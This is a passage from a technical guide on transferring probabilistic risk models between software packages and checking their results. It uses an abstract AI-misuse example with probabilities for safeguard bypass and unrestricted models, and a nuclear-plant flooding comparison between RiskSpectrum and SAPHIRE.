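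The `probability` blocks contain both the numbers and the arrows of the graph. B and C have no parents, so each needs one probability per state, in the order the variable block lists the states. C therefore has a probability of 0.4 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". In the last block, usable-model is the child, and B and C are its parents. Each line gives a state for B and a state for C, followed by the probabilities that usable-model is "yes" and "no". Together, the four lines act as an OR gate, although nothing in the file labels them as one. The probability of a usable model is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

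BIF also has a shorter notation without the parents' states:

```
table 1.0 1.0 1.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0;
```

The first four numbers are the probabilities of "yes" for the four combinations of parents, and the last four are those of "no". Cozman's *The Interchange Format for Bayesian Networks* specifies that a program fills a table that is too short with zeros and ignores surplus numbers. If the final 1.0 were missing, both "yes" and "no" would have a probability of zero for usable-model whenever B and C are both "no". The overall probabilities of "yes" and "no" would then add up to 0.7 instead of 1, and a program that rescaled them to add up to 1 would report that a usable model is certain.

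The specification contains mistakes. In one example, a car's fuel gauge depends on whether there is fuel and on the strength of the battery. Cozman lists the probabilities for all six combinations, then gives a shorter version, meant to be equivalent, that uses a default for most of them. The shorter version omits the line for a car with fuel and a strong battery, so the default applies and the probability of the gauge's first state drops from 0.999 to zero. Another example uses the whole numbers 0 and 1 in a table, although the text requires a decimal point or an exponent. Programs written from the text could therefore accept different files from programs written from the examples.

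### Table order

A table without labels has the right meaning only if both programs count through the combinations in the same order. Suppose that an attack's chance of success depends on whether the group is skilled, which has a probability of 0.8, and whether monitoring is down, which has a probability of 0.2. The developer's file lists the chances of success as 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The auditor's program assumes that the first parent changes fastest instead of the second, and so swaps the two middle entries:

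| Skilled group | Monitoring down | Probability of this combination | Chance of success, correct | Chance of success, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| No | No | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Overall** | | | **0.376** | **0.556** |

The overall probability of success rises by almost half, but nothing would trigger a warning from the program, because every entry is a valid probability and the chances of success and failure still add up to 1 in each row.

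Confusing the child with a parent is easier to detect. A program that read the short table for usable-model in pairs, as "yes" and "no" for each combination, would get 1 and 1, 1 and 0, 0 and 0, and 0 and 1. The first and third pairs do not add up to 1.

Some tables are the same whichever parent changes fastest. Usable-model is one of them, because its middle entries are both 1, so transferring it successfully doesn't show that the program read the parents in the right order. A reversed order would change the result in the full attack example. If its harm table lists the parents as A, B, C, D, a program that reversed them would calculate (D and (C or B)) or A, and the probability of harm would be 0.628 instead of 0.478.

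Programmers do make mistakes of this kind. In May 2018 aGrUM's developers, whose library is the basis of pyAgrum, fixed what *BIFReaderTestSuite.h* describes as a second bug in how the BIF reader orders parents. Sometimes a program has to reverse the order to get the right answer. Højsgaard's *Load and save Hugin net files*, part of the R package gRain, reverses the list of parents both when reading and when writing a NET file, because R and Hugin count through tables in opposite directions.

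A developer can avoid the problem by labelling the entries. The longer BIF notation names each parent's state, so the lines can appear in any order. XBN numbers the states instead, so a line marked "0 1" applies when the first parent is in its first state and the second parent is in its second. These labels stay correct only if the states keep their order. If a translator sorted "yes" and "no" alphabetically without renumbering the lines, it would apply the "yes" lines to "no" and the "no" lines to "yes".

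### Rounding

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 0.00004 probability of success and the export program writes four decimal places. The file then contains 0.0000, and the program that reads it treats success as impossible. With 10,000 independent attempts a year, the original model gives a probability of at least one success of 1 − (1 − 0.00004)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%, while the exported model gives zero.

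A zero also affects calculations that start from evidence. If the auditor enters the observation that an attempt has succeeded, the original program can infer the likely causes. The exported model assigns that observation a probability of zero, so the second program can't infer the causes and should report a contradiction.

Rounding distorts other small values. At four decimal places, 0.00006 becomes 0.0001, which is 67% too high. The probabilities of three equally likely states become 0.3333 each and add up to 0.9999. Some programs adjust such a table to add up to 1 and keep running, as pgmpy has done since September 2021. The adjustment is harmless in this case, but a program that also rescaled tables with larger discrepancies could hide a mistyped entry.

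The opposite error, too many digits, has stopped a calculation in OpenMarkov, the program for which Arias and colleagues' group first designed ProbModelXML. OpenMarkov's *Floating point problem* describes a model in which the program turned an age of 23.4 into a state named "23.400000000000002". It then searched for that name among the existing states, comparing names as text, and stopped when it found no match.

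Exporting probabilities with 17 significant digits avoids rounding errors, because that is enough to restore any double-precision number exactly. BIF accepts exponents, so a program can write 0.00004 as 4.0E-5. The auditor should check the smallest numbers in the exported file before running the model, since a zero might mean that an event is impossible or only that its probability was rounded.

### Flattening rules into tables

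Modellers often describe a large table with a short rule. A common one is the noisy-OR, in which each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, independently of the others. It needs one number per cause, and sometimes one more for causes outside the model.

In the attack example, a group with a suitable model might still fail to use it. Suppose that a bypass of the safeguards (B) leads to working assistance with probability 0.8, and an unrestricted model (C) does so with probability 0.6. If both are present, assistance fails only if both fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. A program that exports this rule as a table writes:

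| B | C | Probability of working assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 |
| No | No | 0.00 |

With B at 0.5 and C at 0.4, the rule and the table both give 0.544. The auditor can reproduce the developer's number but may get a wrong result when an input changes. If new tests lower the chance for B from 0.8 to 0.5, the developer changes one number, the program recalculates the first row as 0.80, and the result falls to 0.430. An auditor who has only the table might change the second row to 0.50 and leave the first at 0.92, which gives 0.454.

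A careful auditor could notice that 0.92 fits the noisy-OR formula and reconstruct the rule. But the table can't show whether the developer used the rule or asked an expert about all four cases. With ten causes, the rule needs ten numbers and the table has 1,024 rows, so an auditor couldn't realistically reconstruct the rule by eye.

BIF has no settled notation for a noisy-OR. Cozman suggests naming the rule in a property and listing only the rows from which a program can calculate the rest. But properties are free text, and a program that ignored this one would treat the short list as the whole table. It would find no row for two causes together and might assign that case a probability of zero.

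Exporting equations for continuous variables as tables loses more information. The program has to divide each variable's range into intervals and calculate a probability for each interval. The table omits the distribution's parameters, and results calculated from it depend partly on the choice of intervals. Suppose that the damage from an attack follows a lognormal distribution with a median of $1 million. The exported table might give probabilities for damage below $1 million, from $1 million to $10 million, and above $10 million. An auditor could calculate the chance of damage above $5 million from the original equation but not from this table.

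It is safer for software to reject a file than to flatten its equations into tables without warning. Hugin's NET format can define a variable as a function of other variables, and gRain stops with an error when it reads such a definition. The auditor then knows that something is missing and can ask the developer for the equation or a table that states its intervals.

### Round-trip tests

In a round-trip test, someone saves a model in another format, loads it again and compares the copy with the original. pyAgrum's *Loading and saving graphical models* reports such a test for ten formats, using two models. The first was Asia, a textbook network of eight variables about lung disease. The second had four variables of mixed types: two with text labels, an age from 20 to 60, and a temperature divided into three intervals.

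| Format | Asia network | Network with mixed types |
|---|---|---|
| BIF, NET, DSL (another GeNIe format) | Variable types changed | Failed |
| XDSL | Variable types changed | Variable types changed |
| UAI | Names and labels lost | Names and labels lost |
| O3PRM | No loss found | Failed |
| XMLBIF, Python's pickle format, pyAgrum's two own formats | No loss found | No loss found |

Changing a variable's type matters even if its labels are preserved, as they were in XDSL. If the ages were read back as 41 text labels, a program could still calculate the probability of each age, but it could not compare 40 with 39 as numbers or calculate an average age. A failed transfer is less dangerous because nobody can mistake it for a successful one.

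pyAgrum's test compares only the names, labels and types of the variables, so "no loss found" does not show that a format preserves the probabilities. A format could swap the middle entries of every table or round every small value to zero and still pass. To test the probabilities as well, an auditor would need to compare every entry in every table, matched by the names of the states, and then a few calculated results.

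The comparison itself can be faulty. According to pgmpy's changelog, the library's check for whether two tables are equal ignored the order of state names until a fix in June 2021, so it could treat two tables as equal even though the same numbers belonged to different states.

Saving a model and reloading it in the same program can hide an error that the program makes when writing and reverses when reading, even if every value is compared. This is why the outside check mattered in the Brunsbüttel trial. If the developer's program swaps the middle entries of the skilled-group table when writing the file and swaps them back when reading it, the reloaded model gives the correct 0.376, but an auditor's program that follows the specification gives 0.556. The auditor may suspect their own program, although the developer's program wrote the faulty file.

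Such mismatches have occurred with pgmpy, whose developers corrected its exporter in March 2022 to produce standard BIF and changed its importer in 2023 to read pyAgrum's files. Both libraries had claimed to support BIF before these changes. pgmpy's exporter also used to replace commas in state names with underscores without warning, so a script that looked up a state by its original name would not find it.

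XMLBIF's good result needs the same caution. pyAgrum's *Input/Output Formats for Bayesian Networks* recommends XMLBIF for exchange with other software and guarantees that it preserves the whole model, but that guarantee can only cover files read by pyAgrum itself. XMLBIF has no standard place for a range of ages or a temperature interval, so pyAgrum presumably stores these in a way that other programs may ignore.

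The most useful test before an exchange is a small network whose answer the auditor has worked out by hand. It should include a node with two parents, one with two states and one with three, a different number in every table entry, and one probability as small as 0.00004. The developer saves the network in the first program and the auditor opens it in the second. If the result is wrong, the auditor can read the file, which is plain text in most of these formats, to see which program made the mistake.

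A flattened table gives the right result with the original parameters, so to detect flattening, the developer and the auditor should also each change the same parameter and recalculate. In the noisy-OR example, the developer lowers one number to 0.5 and gets 0.430. The auditor finds no such number to change, which shows that the export did not preserve the noisy-OR rule.

### Where the numbers came from

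Open-PSA files and Bayesian network files leave out different information. An Open-PSA file labels an OR gate as one, while the reader of a BIF file has to infer it from the probability table. That table can also specify directly that a cause produces its effect only 80% of the time. A fault tree needs an extra basic event to represent this.

Neither kind of file requires the developer to explain a number. In the attack example, B has a probability of 0.5 in both formats. The developer may have seen the safeguards fail in 50 of 100 tests, averaged the guesses of five experts, or picked a round number to get the model running. Those origins justify very different amounts of trust, but all three produce the same file. In BIF the line would be `table 0.5 0.5;`. An export might contain the same line if the developer's program gave every new variable equal probabilities and nobody changed them.

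A developer can record the reason in a BIF property, an Open-PSA label or a ProbModelXML comment. The solver does not need these notes, so running the model will not show that one is missing or out of date. A translator may also remove them. For example, *foreign read*, the part of bnlearn that imports BIF, DSC and NET files, has a step that deletes properties. An auditor who imported the attack example that way would keep the 0.5 for B but lose the line saying what B means.

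## Why Bayesian network programs disagree

A Bayesian network can give a different result in the auditor's program than in the original, even when every table transfers intact. But the results should match almost to the last digit if every variable has a fixed list of states, every table is complete and both programs solve the network exactly.

### Exact solutions of discrete networks

One exact method, variable elimination, removes variables until only the one of interest is left. To remove a variable, the program multiplies the tables that mention it and adds up the entries over its states. Suppose the attack example has two intermediate variables, "usable model" (B or C) and "AI route" (A and a usable model):

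1. Removing B and C leaves a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 for a usable model.
2. Removing A and "usable model" leaves 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the AI route.
3. Removing "AI route" and D leaves 1 − 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.478 for harm.

A different order could produce larger tables along the way and take longer, but the answer would be the same. Many programs use a junction tree instead. They group the variables into overlapping clusters, connect the clusters in a tree and pass totals between neighbours in both directions. This gives the probability of every variable at once. Both methods can also use evidence. For example, if harm has occurred, the probability that D happened rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.478, or 0.209.

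The two methods do the same sums in a different order, and computers usually carry about 16 digits, so a difference in the twelfth digit comes from rounding. A difference in the third digit means that the programs have different tables or different evidence, or that one of them is not solving the network exactly.

Programs that solve a Bayesian network exactly don't drop unlikely combinations below a cut-off or count overlapping cut sets twice, as fault tree programs can. They should all return 0.478 for the attack example. But fault trees contain only events that happen or don't, whereas analysts often add continuous quantities such as financial losses to a Bayesian network. Most programs then have to approximate, which can cause larger errors than a cut-off would.

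Few published studies run the same network in several of the main programs (GeNIe, Hugin, Netica, AgenaRisk and the open libraries) and compare the results. Surveys such as *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (2025) compare features, including the learning algorithms each package offers. In a small exception, *Application possibilities of LBN for civil engineering issues*, Siemaszko and Apollo gave OpenMarkov, Hugin and AgenaRisk the same table of 20,000 invented cases for a network of three variables (a building's condition, cracks in its walls and heat loss). All three programs produced the same conditional probabilities.

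That agreement is reassuring, but the test was easy, since a program can get those probabilities by dividing one count by another. The programs differed when they also had to find the arrows. Hugin recovered the original network, OpenMarkov's automatic method connected heat loss and the building's condition wrongly, and AgenaRisk could not learn arrows. If OpenMarkov only reversed the arrow between those two variables, its network could still represent the same probabilities, because data alone cannot always show which way an arrow points. An auditor should load the developer's finished network rather than learn it again from the data.

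### Sampling when the evidence is rare

Solving a Bayesian network exactly can take too much memory if many variables depend on one another. Some programs then estimate the probabilities by drawing random cases from the network and counting how often each outcome occurs. The feature table in *pgmpy* (2023) lists both exact and approximate methods for pgmpy and bnlearn, but only approximate ones for pomegranate, another Python library. Two people who report using a Bayesian network may therefore have calculated their results quite differently.

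Sampling works well for common outcomes but poorly for questions that start from a rare observation. The simplest method discards every draw that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence is a successful attack with a probability of 0.00004, a million draws leave about 40 usable ones. The attackers might have had inside help in 10 of those in one run and 14 in the next, so the program would report 25% and then 35% for the same network. Better methods force every draw to match the evidence and weight each one, but a few draws with very large weights can then dominate the result.

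An auditor can recognise this problem because the answer changes with the random seed, and changes more as the evidence becomes rarer. Running both programs without evidence should bring their results much closer together. If the network is small enough to solve exactly, the exact answer will show whether sampling error caused the disagreement.

### Cutting continuous variables into intervals

Exact methods work for only some networks with continuous variables, mainly those built from normal distributions in a particular way. For the rest, the usual alternative to sampling is discretisation, dividing a variable's range into intervals and treating each interval as a state. Finer intervals give more accurate results but need more memory and computing time. A variable with four parents, each divided into 20 intervals, needs a table covering 160,000 combinations of parent states.

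Fenton, Radliński and Neil, in *Improved Bayesian Networks for Software Project Risk Assessment Using Dynamic Discretisation*, show how much the intervals can matter. They took a model that predicts defects in software and solved it in one program, AgenaRisk 4.0.4, first with intervals fixed in advance and then with intervals that the program chose during the calculation. For one scenario, the predictions of how many defects would remain after testing and repair were:

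| Intervals | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 668 | 538 | 712 | 13 seconds |
| Chosen by the program, at most 10 rounds | 179 | 118 | 249 | 19 seconds |
| Chosen by the program, at most 25 rounds | 161 | 104 | 230 | 2 minutes 3 seconds |

The mean with fixed intervals is about four times the lowest figure. Fenton and colleagues blame the wide intervals at the ends of the scales. The last interval for software size, for example, ran from 500,000 to 10 million lines of code, and the model treated every project in it as if it were in the middle. A small probability in such an interval raises the mean. The median fell by a similar proportion. A few extreme values of the final variable would not explain that, so errors probably also built up in earlier variables.

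Arithmetic on intervals also adds spread. If the program has only the information that two numbers are each between 40 and 59, it can narrow their sum only to between 80 and 118, even if the true values are 41 and 42. Fenton and colleagues give this as a second reason why the standard deviation fell.

They had no exact answer to compare with, but they had already noticed that the old model's predictions were too pessimistic for projects outside its original scope. The numbers come from an old version of AgenaRisk and may not hold for the current one. Even so, the last two rows of the table show that the same model in the same program gave a mean 11% higher with 10 rounds than with 25. The number of rounds is set for the whole model, and an auditor who doesn't know it could mistake this difference for a translation error.

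#### How a program chooses its own intervals

The method in the last two rows is called dynamic discretisation. The program starts with a few intervals, solves the network, estimates which interval of each variable represents the curve worst, and cuts that interval in half. It repeats these steps until the results settle or it reaches its round limit. Because it solves the network with the evidence included, it puts the narrow intervals where the evidence makes values likely. Intervals chosen without evidence can represent the curve poorly once the user enters an unlikely observation.

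In *Fast approximate inference in hybrid Bayesian networks using dynamic discretisation*, Langseth, Marquez and Neil looked for networks on which AgenaRisk's algorithm would fail. In one, X is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and Y is X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. X's distribution is flat and looks the same however finely the program divides it, so the algorithm did not divide X further. It therefore missed the connection between X and Y, and could not infer that X should be close to 0.1 when Y is 0.1.

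In the other, Y is almost equal to X, because X has a standard deviation of 100,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. To fill in the table, the program checked the curve for Y at eight values of X in each interval. The curve was so narrow that it fell between them, and the calculated distribution of Y was far from correct. Langseth and colleagues got good results in both cases after changing the algorithm to keep dividing flat variables and to blur narrow curves in the early rounds.

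Near-exact links are common in risk models, since a total loss is the sum of its parts. An auditor can run these two small networks, whose answers are known, to see whether a particular version of a program handles such links. In the developer's own model, the simplest check is to double the number of intervals or rounds in both programs. If the gap between their results shrinks, discretisation caused at least part of it. If the gap stays the same, the auditor can give both programs the same table of intervals and see whether their results agree.

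Programs can also assign a value that falls exactly on a boundary to different intervals. Arias and colleagues point out that ProbModelXML records whether a boundary belongs to the interval on its left or its right, but Netica's format does not. This rarely matters for a smooth curve, but it can change the results greatly if 70% of years have a loss of exactly zero and zero is a boundary, because that 70% could end up in either "no loss" or "some loss".

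### A lognormal loss with an upper limit

Many programs require an upper limit for each continuous variable. Suppose the loss from an attack is lognormal with a median of $1 million and a σ of 2, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss's natural logarithm. The mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), which is $1 million × e², or about $7.4 million.

Now suppose that the auditor's program cuts off the range at $100 million and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Only about 1% of losses are above the limit, but they account for 38% of the mean:

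| Upper limit | Share of losses above it | Mean reported |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.1% | $4.6 million |
| $1 billion | 0.03% | $6.9 million |
| $10 billion | 0.0002% | $7.4 million |
| None | – | $7.4 million |

Rescaling is only one way to treat the excess. A program that counted every larger loss as exactly $100 million would report a mean of $5.6 million. One that spread the 1% evenly across a last interval from $100 million to $10 billion would report about $58 million. *Intro to BNs*, a teaching page about Hugin, describes intervals that run to infinity, but a program needs a finite value for such an interval to calculate a mean.

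AgenaRisk leaves the choice of limits to the user. According to *Appendix E*, a reference list of its statistical distributions, the user has to match the limits to the distribution, and the program does not check whether they are sensible. An auditor who rebuilds the model from its description may not find the limits there, especially if the developer thought of them as a software detail.

When two programs agree closely on the median but differ widely on the mean, the limit is probably the cause. With the limit at $100 million, the median is still $0.97 million, but the 99th percentile drops from $105 million to $59 million, and one program can report a mean 60% higher than the other. To confirm the cause, the auditor should raise the limit tenfold at a time until the mean stops changing, adding intervals as the range grows so that they don't become too wide.

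The developer would also need to confirm whether the $100 million limit is deliberate. If it is there because the victim has no more than that to lose, $4.6 million or $5.6 million could be the right answer.

### Monte Carlo and a network on the same cyber risk model

*A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, from Queen Mary University of London, provides the best evidence on whether the two methods agree. In it, Wang, Neil and Fenton applied both methods to FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used model of the losses from cyber attacks. FAIR calculates how many damaging events occur in a period, how much each one costs, and the total loss. The cyber attack model that Murray and colleagues describe has a similar structure.

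They compared three calculations:

- The Open FAIR Risk Analysis Tool is an Excel program. It accepts only triangular distributions, which the user defines by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. To save time it does not simulate the total loss afresh, but interpolates between stored results.
- The Bayesian network ran in AgenaRisk. For each possible number of events, it calculates the distribution of their total cost, then weights these distributions by how likely each number is.
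- A plain Monte Carlo program in Matlab drew a number of events, drew a cost for each and added them up. Wang and colleagues repeated this a million times per test and used the result as the reference.

They took 1,000 samples from each of the first two and used the J divergence to measure how far each was from the reference. The J divergence between distributions p and q is the average of ln(p/q) under p plus the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is zero if the distributions are identical. For two normal curves of equal width, it is the square of the gap between their means in standard deviations, so a J divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations, and 0.6 corresponds to a gap of almost 0.8.

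| Inputs | Number of tests | Excel tool, average J | Network, average J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, direct losses only | 7 | 0.0236 | 0.0230 |
| Triangular, direct and secondary losses | 5 | 0.0284 | 0.0160 |
| Number of events with a long tail | 3 | 0.6066 | 0.0103 |
| Other distributions | 4 | 0.2227 | 0.0354 |
| Fixed number of events | 7 | 0.0768 | 0.0183 |

With triangular inputs, all three calculations agree well. The network's small advantage in the first row means little, because even a perfect program would not match the reference exactly with 1,000 samples. At the 99th percentile, which matters more for rare disasters, the Excel tool was closer to the reference in five of those seven tests. In one, the reference was 46,792, the Excel tool gave 46,787 and the network gave 49,883. Either chance or extra spread from the network's intervals could explain a gap of that size.

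The Excel tool failed on the long-tailed inputs. In the first of those tests, all three means were about 14,000, but the 99th percentile was 29,705 in the Excel tool, 43,254 in the network and 42,892 in the reference. The Excel tool's figure was 31% too low, which a comparison of means alone would have missed. When the number of events followed a binomial distribution (50 attempts, each with a 20% chance of success), the tool's 99th percentile was instead 19% too high.

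These results show auditors that two quite different methods, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo, can agree on a model of this kind, including its upper tail to within a few per cent, if both use the same distributions. They don't show that Bayesian networks are better, because the reference was itself a Monte Carlo calculation and the network did well by agreeing with it. The spreadsheet failed because it replaced the specified inputs with triangular distributions and took shortcuts with stored results. Neil and Fenton also work for Agena, the company behind AgenaRisk, and the tests included cases chosen to expose the spreadsheet's weaknesses.

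### Rules that mean different things in different programs

A developer may have entered a rule instead of a full table. Even if the rule transfers intact, the auditor's program must interpret it the same way as the developer's program. In the earlier noisy-OR, a bypass (B) leads to working assistance with probability 0.8, and an unrestricted model (C) does so with probability 0.6. Suppose causes outside the network also do so, with probability 0.4.

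The 0.8 could be the chance of assistance when B is the only listed cause present and the outside causes are still at work. MSBNx's *Performing Standard Assessment*, a help page for Microsoft's program, defines its numbers this way. Its example is the chance that a car starts if the only thing wrong is the spark plugs. The 0.8 could also be the effect of B alone, to which the program then adds the outside causes. With B at 0.5 and C at 0.4, the first reading gives an overall probability of 0.65 and the second gives 0.73. Without outside causes, both give 0.544, so a test model that omits them would not reveal the difference.

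The result also depends on which state of each parent counts as normal. MSBNx marks that state in brackets. If another program used the first listed state as the normal one, and that state was "yes", it would treat the absence of a bypass as the cause. Without outside causes, the result would be 0.616 instead of 0.544.

Two queries can tell these errors apart. With every cause absent, the result should equal the probability for outside causes, and any other result suggests that the normal state is wrong. With only B present, a result of 0.8 means that the program uses the first reading, and 0.88 (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) means the second.

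Ranked nodes, which AgenaRisk offers for scales such as low, medium and high, are harder to reproduce. The program gives each state an interval on a scale from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average of the parents and spreads probability around it with a normal curve cut off at 0 and 1. It must choose which points within each parent's interval to use. Suppose "high" covers the top third of the scale, and the child's curve is centered on the value of its only parent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the parent is high, the chance that the child is also high is 75% using only the two ends of the parent's interval, but 88% averaging over the whole interval. AgenaRisk has a setting for the number of points, and Fenton and colleagues say that a higher number reduces the probabilities in the tails.

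If two programs disagree about a rule of this sort, the developer can export the table that the rule produced, and the auditor can load that table instead. If the results then match, this shows that the programs define the rule differently.

### Default values and priors

Programs fill in missing values with defaults, which may differ from one program to another. *Risk Assessment and Decision Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, a textbook, describes an AgenaRisk variable for the water level at the end of the day. The variable has three states, and its two parents have three and four, so its probability table has 36 cells. All the cells start out equal, which gives each state a probability of one third until somebody changes it. If a developer fills in 11 of the 12 parent combinations and forgets the last, the model still runs, using the default for that combination.

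A translation should copy the forgotten entries along with the rest of the table, so a rebuild is more likely to expose them. A quick search for rows whose probabilities are all equal will find candidates, though some may be deliberate.

Defaults matter more when the auditor learns the tables from the developer's data. Programs often add a prior, a small number of imaginary cases, so that an outcome missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. Comments in the Bayes Net Toolbox code hosted by GeneNetwork describe two ways to do this. One adds the chosen weight to every cell of the table, while the other, the default, divides the weight among all the cells.

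Suppose that a safeguard either holds or fails, that it has two parents with two states each, and that one combination of parent states has five tests and no failures. Without a prior, the estimated probability of failure is 0. Adding a prior weight of 1 to every cell of the probability table gives 1/(5 + 2), or 14%. Dividing that weight among the table's eight cells gives 0.125/(5 + 0.25), or 2.4%. With 5,000 tests and no failures, all three estimates would be below 0.03%.

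If two programs disagree most where data are scarce, that is a sign that they use different priors. To check, the auditor can set the prior to zero in both programs, if they allow it, and compare the learned probability tables before running any queries. Siemaszko and Apollo report that AgenaRisk by default ignores the probabilities already in a table when it learns from data, but that the user can give them some weight. If the developer used that option to mix expert estimates with data, the auditor cannot reproduce the table from the data alone.

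### What "80% sure" means

Observations can be uncertain. Suppose that, in the attack example, an incident report leaves analysts "80% sure" that D happened, meaning that another group succeeded without AI. D had a probability of 0.1 before the report. Programs can treat the new information in at least two ways.

If 80% is the new probability of D, the program replaces 0.1 with 0.8, and the probability of harm rises from 0.478 to 0.884. If the 80% instead describes the strength of the report, so that such a report is four times as likely when D has happened as when it has not, the program combines it with the earlier probability of 0.1. The probability of D is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, and the probability of harm is 0.598.

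Inconsistent terminology makes this worse. Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015) call the first kind probabilistic evidence and the second kind likelihood evidence. They also distinguish probabilistic evidence that stays fixed from probabilistic evidence that later observations can change. If the analysts then learn that harm did occur, D stays at 0.8 if the evidence is fixed and rises to 0.90 if it can change. The manual for gRain (2023) uses "virtual", "soft" and "likelihood" evidence as names for the same thing, so an auditor can't assume that a menu item called "soft evidence" means what the developer meant by the term.

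If the results agree when there is no evidence or the evidence is certain, but differ when it is uncertain, this is almost certainly the reason. The auditor can confirm it by entering 80% for one variable and reading that variable's probability immediately afterwards. If it is exactly 80%, the program replaced the old probability. The test doesn't work on a variable that starts at 0.5, such as B, because both methods then give 80%.

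## Deciding whether two results agree

Even after an auditor has matched the files, settings and evidence, the two programs will often return slightly different numbers. It is best to decide before the run how large a difference is acceptable, because almost any gap can look acceptable to someone who has just spent months on a translation. People also tend to stop looking for mistakes once results agree, so an auditor who keeps correcting a translation until its total is close to the developer's can miss two errors that cancel each other out.

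Different outputs of the model need different tolerances. A point estimate involves no chance, so two programs that use the same formula should agree to the last printed digit. A Monte Carlo mean changes with each new seed. A tolerance of 5% would be far too loose for the point estimate and could be too strict for the Monte Carlo mean.

### A flooding model in RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE

Berchtold and Eraerds moved a working model from RiskSpectrum to SAPHIRE and published both sets of results in *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison for a Plant Internal Flooding* (2023). They work for GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation.

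The model calculates the probability that, once a pipe has broken, water will reach the pumps that cool a reactor after a shutdown. The pipe supplies water for firefighting and breaks in the ring-shaped space around the reactor, letting in about 500 cubic metres of water an hour. Sensors have to raise an alarm, the control room has to recognise the leak, and staff have to close a valve. If any of these steps fails, the water reaches the pumps about two and a half hours after the break.

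A GRS tool called pyRiskRobot converted the fault trees, basic events, parameters and house events. It replaced characters that SAPHIRE does not accept in names and added prefixes showing each element's original type. The team rebuilt the event trees by hand. It also manually replaced RiskSpectrum's exchange events with extra gates, because SAPHIRE has no similar feature. Some distribution types exist in only one program or work differently in the two. For example, RiskSpectrum can draw a curve through any number of points, while SAPHIRE offers a triangular distribution.

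GRS repeated the comparison for the project's final report, Berchtold, Eraerds and colleagues (2024), *Vergleichende Bewertung unterschiedlicher Methoden und Codes für eine PSA der Stufe 1*. The table gives the probability of flooding in thousandths, so 1.71 means 0.00171:

| | RiskSpectrum, 2023 | SAPHIRE, 2023 | RiskSpectrum, 2024 | SAPHIRE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
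| Mean | 1.72 | 2.15 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Median | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| 5th percentile | 0.0132 | 0.0121 | 0.0123 | 0.0122 |
| 95th percentile | 5.90 | 6.66 | 6.01 | 6.09 |

In Berchtold and Eraerds's 2023 comparison, SAPHIRE and RiskSpectrum gave matching point estimates, but SAPHIRE's mean was 25% higher. They describe the results of the uncertainty analysis as "very similar", but they had set no tolerance, so a reader cannot tell whether a 25% gap counts as a success. Trull and colleagues report that the usual standard for conversions is a match of better than 90–95%, which the point estimate meets but the mean does not.

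### What could explain the 25% gap

Of the two means, SAPHIRE's is the suspect one. A single event, the control room's failure to recognise the leak, accounts for about 99.7% of the result, so the mean of the result should be almost the same as the mean of that input, which is the value the point estimate uses. RiskSpectrum's mean of 1.72 is as expected, but SAPHIRE's 2.15 is about 26% too high.

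Chance is one possible cause of a difference between two results. The standard error of a sampled mean, its typical distance from the true mean, is s/√n, where n is the number of draws and s is the standard deviation of their results. Quadrupling the number of draws halves the standard error.

An auditor can estimate s from the published percentiles. A lognormal distribution fitted to RiskSpectrum's 2023 median and 95th percentile has a σ of ln(5.90/0.212)/1.645, or about 2.0. Its standard deviation is √(e^(σ²) − 1), or about 7.7, times its mean. The standard error is therefore about 24% of the mean with 1,000 draws and about 8% with 10,000. The error is this large because the highest 0.1% of values contribute roughly 15% of the mean, and a run of 1,000 draws may contain none of them, or three.

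A gap of 25% would therefore be unremarkable after 1,000 draws and surprising after 10,000. Berchtold and Eraerds don't report the number of draws or the seed, so readers can't settle the question from the paper alone.

Differences between distribution types are a less likely cause, because Berchtold and colleagues list the important input as a lognormal with a mean of 0.0017 and an error factor of 30, and both programs define lognormals identically. A copying mistake in the error factor would not explain the gap either. SAPHIRE defines a lognormal by its mean and error factor, so a wrong error factor would shift the median and the percentiles but not the mean. An inconsistency elsewhere in the SAPHIRE model remains possible.

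The later figures also suggest that the gap between the programs is due to chance. Berchtold and Eraerds's *Dynamic and Classic PSA Model Comparison for a Plant Internal Flooding Scenario*, a preprint of the same paper dated 3 November 2023, has a SAPHIRE mean of 1.71 and a 95th percentile of 6.16. RiskSpectrum's figures are the same in both versions, and neither explains why SAPHIRE's changed. For the 2024 report, GRS used 100,000 draws in each program, and the gap between the means shrank to 1.8%.

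The known error factor makes a closer check possible. It gives a standard deviation of 8.4 times the mean, but half of the variance behind that figure comes from values above 1, which a probability cannot have. Smith and Wood explain in SAPHIRE's technical reference manual that the program discards such values and draws again. Without them, the ratio is about 6. The next table compares the observed gaps with the typical gap that chance alone would cause between two independent runs (one standard error of the difference):

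| | Gap in 2023 | Typical gap, 1,000 draws | Typical gap, 10,000 draws | Gap in 2024 | Typical gap, 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 27% | 8% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Median | 7% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 95th percentile | 13% | 20% | 6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

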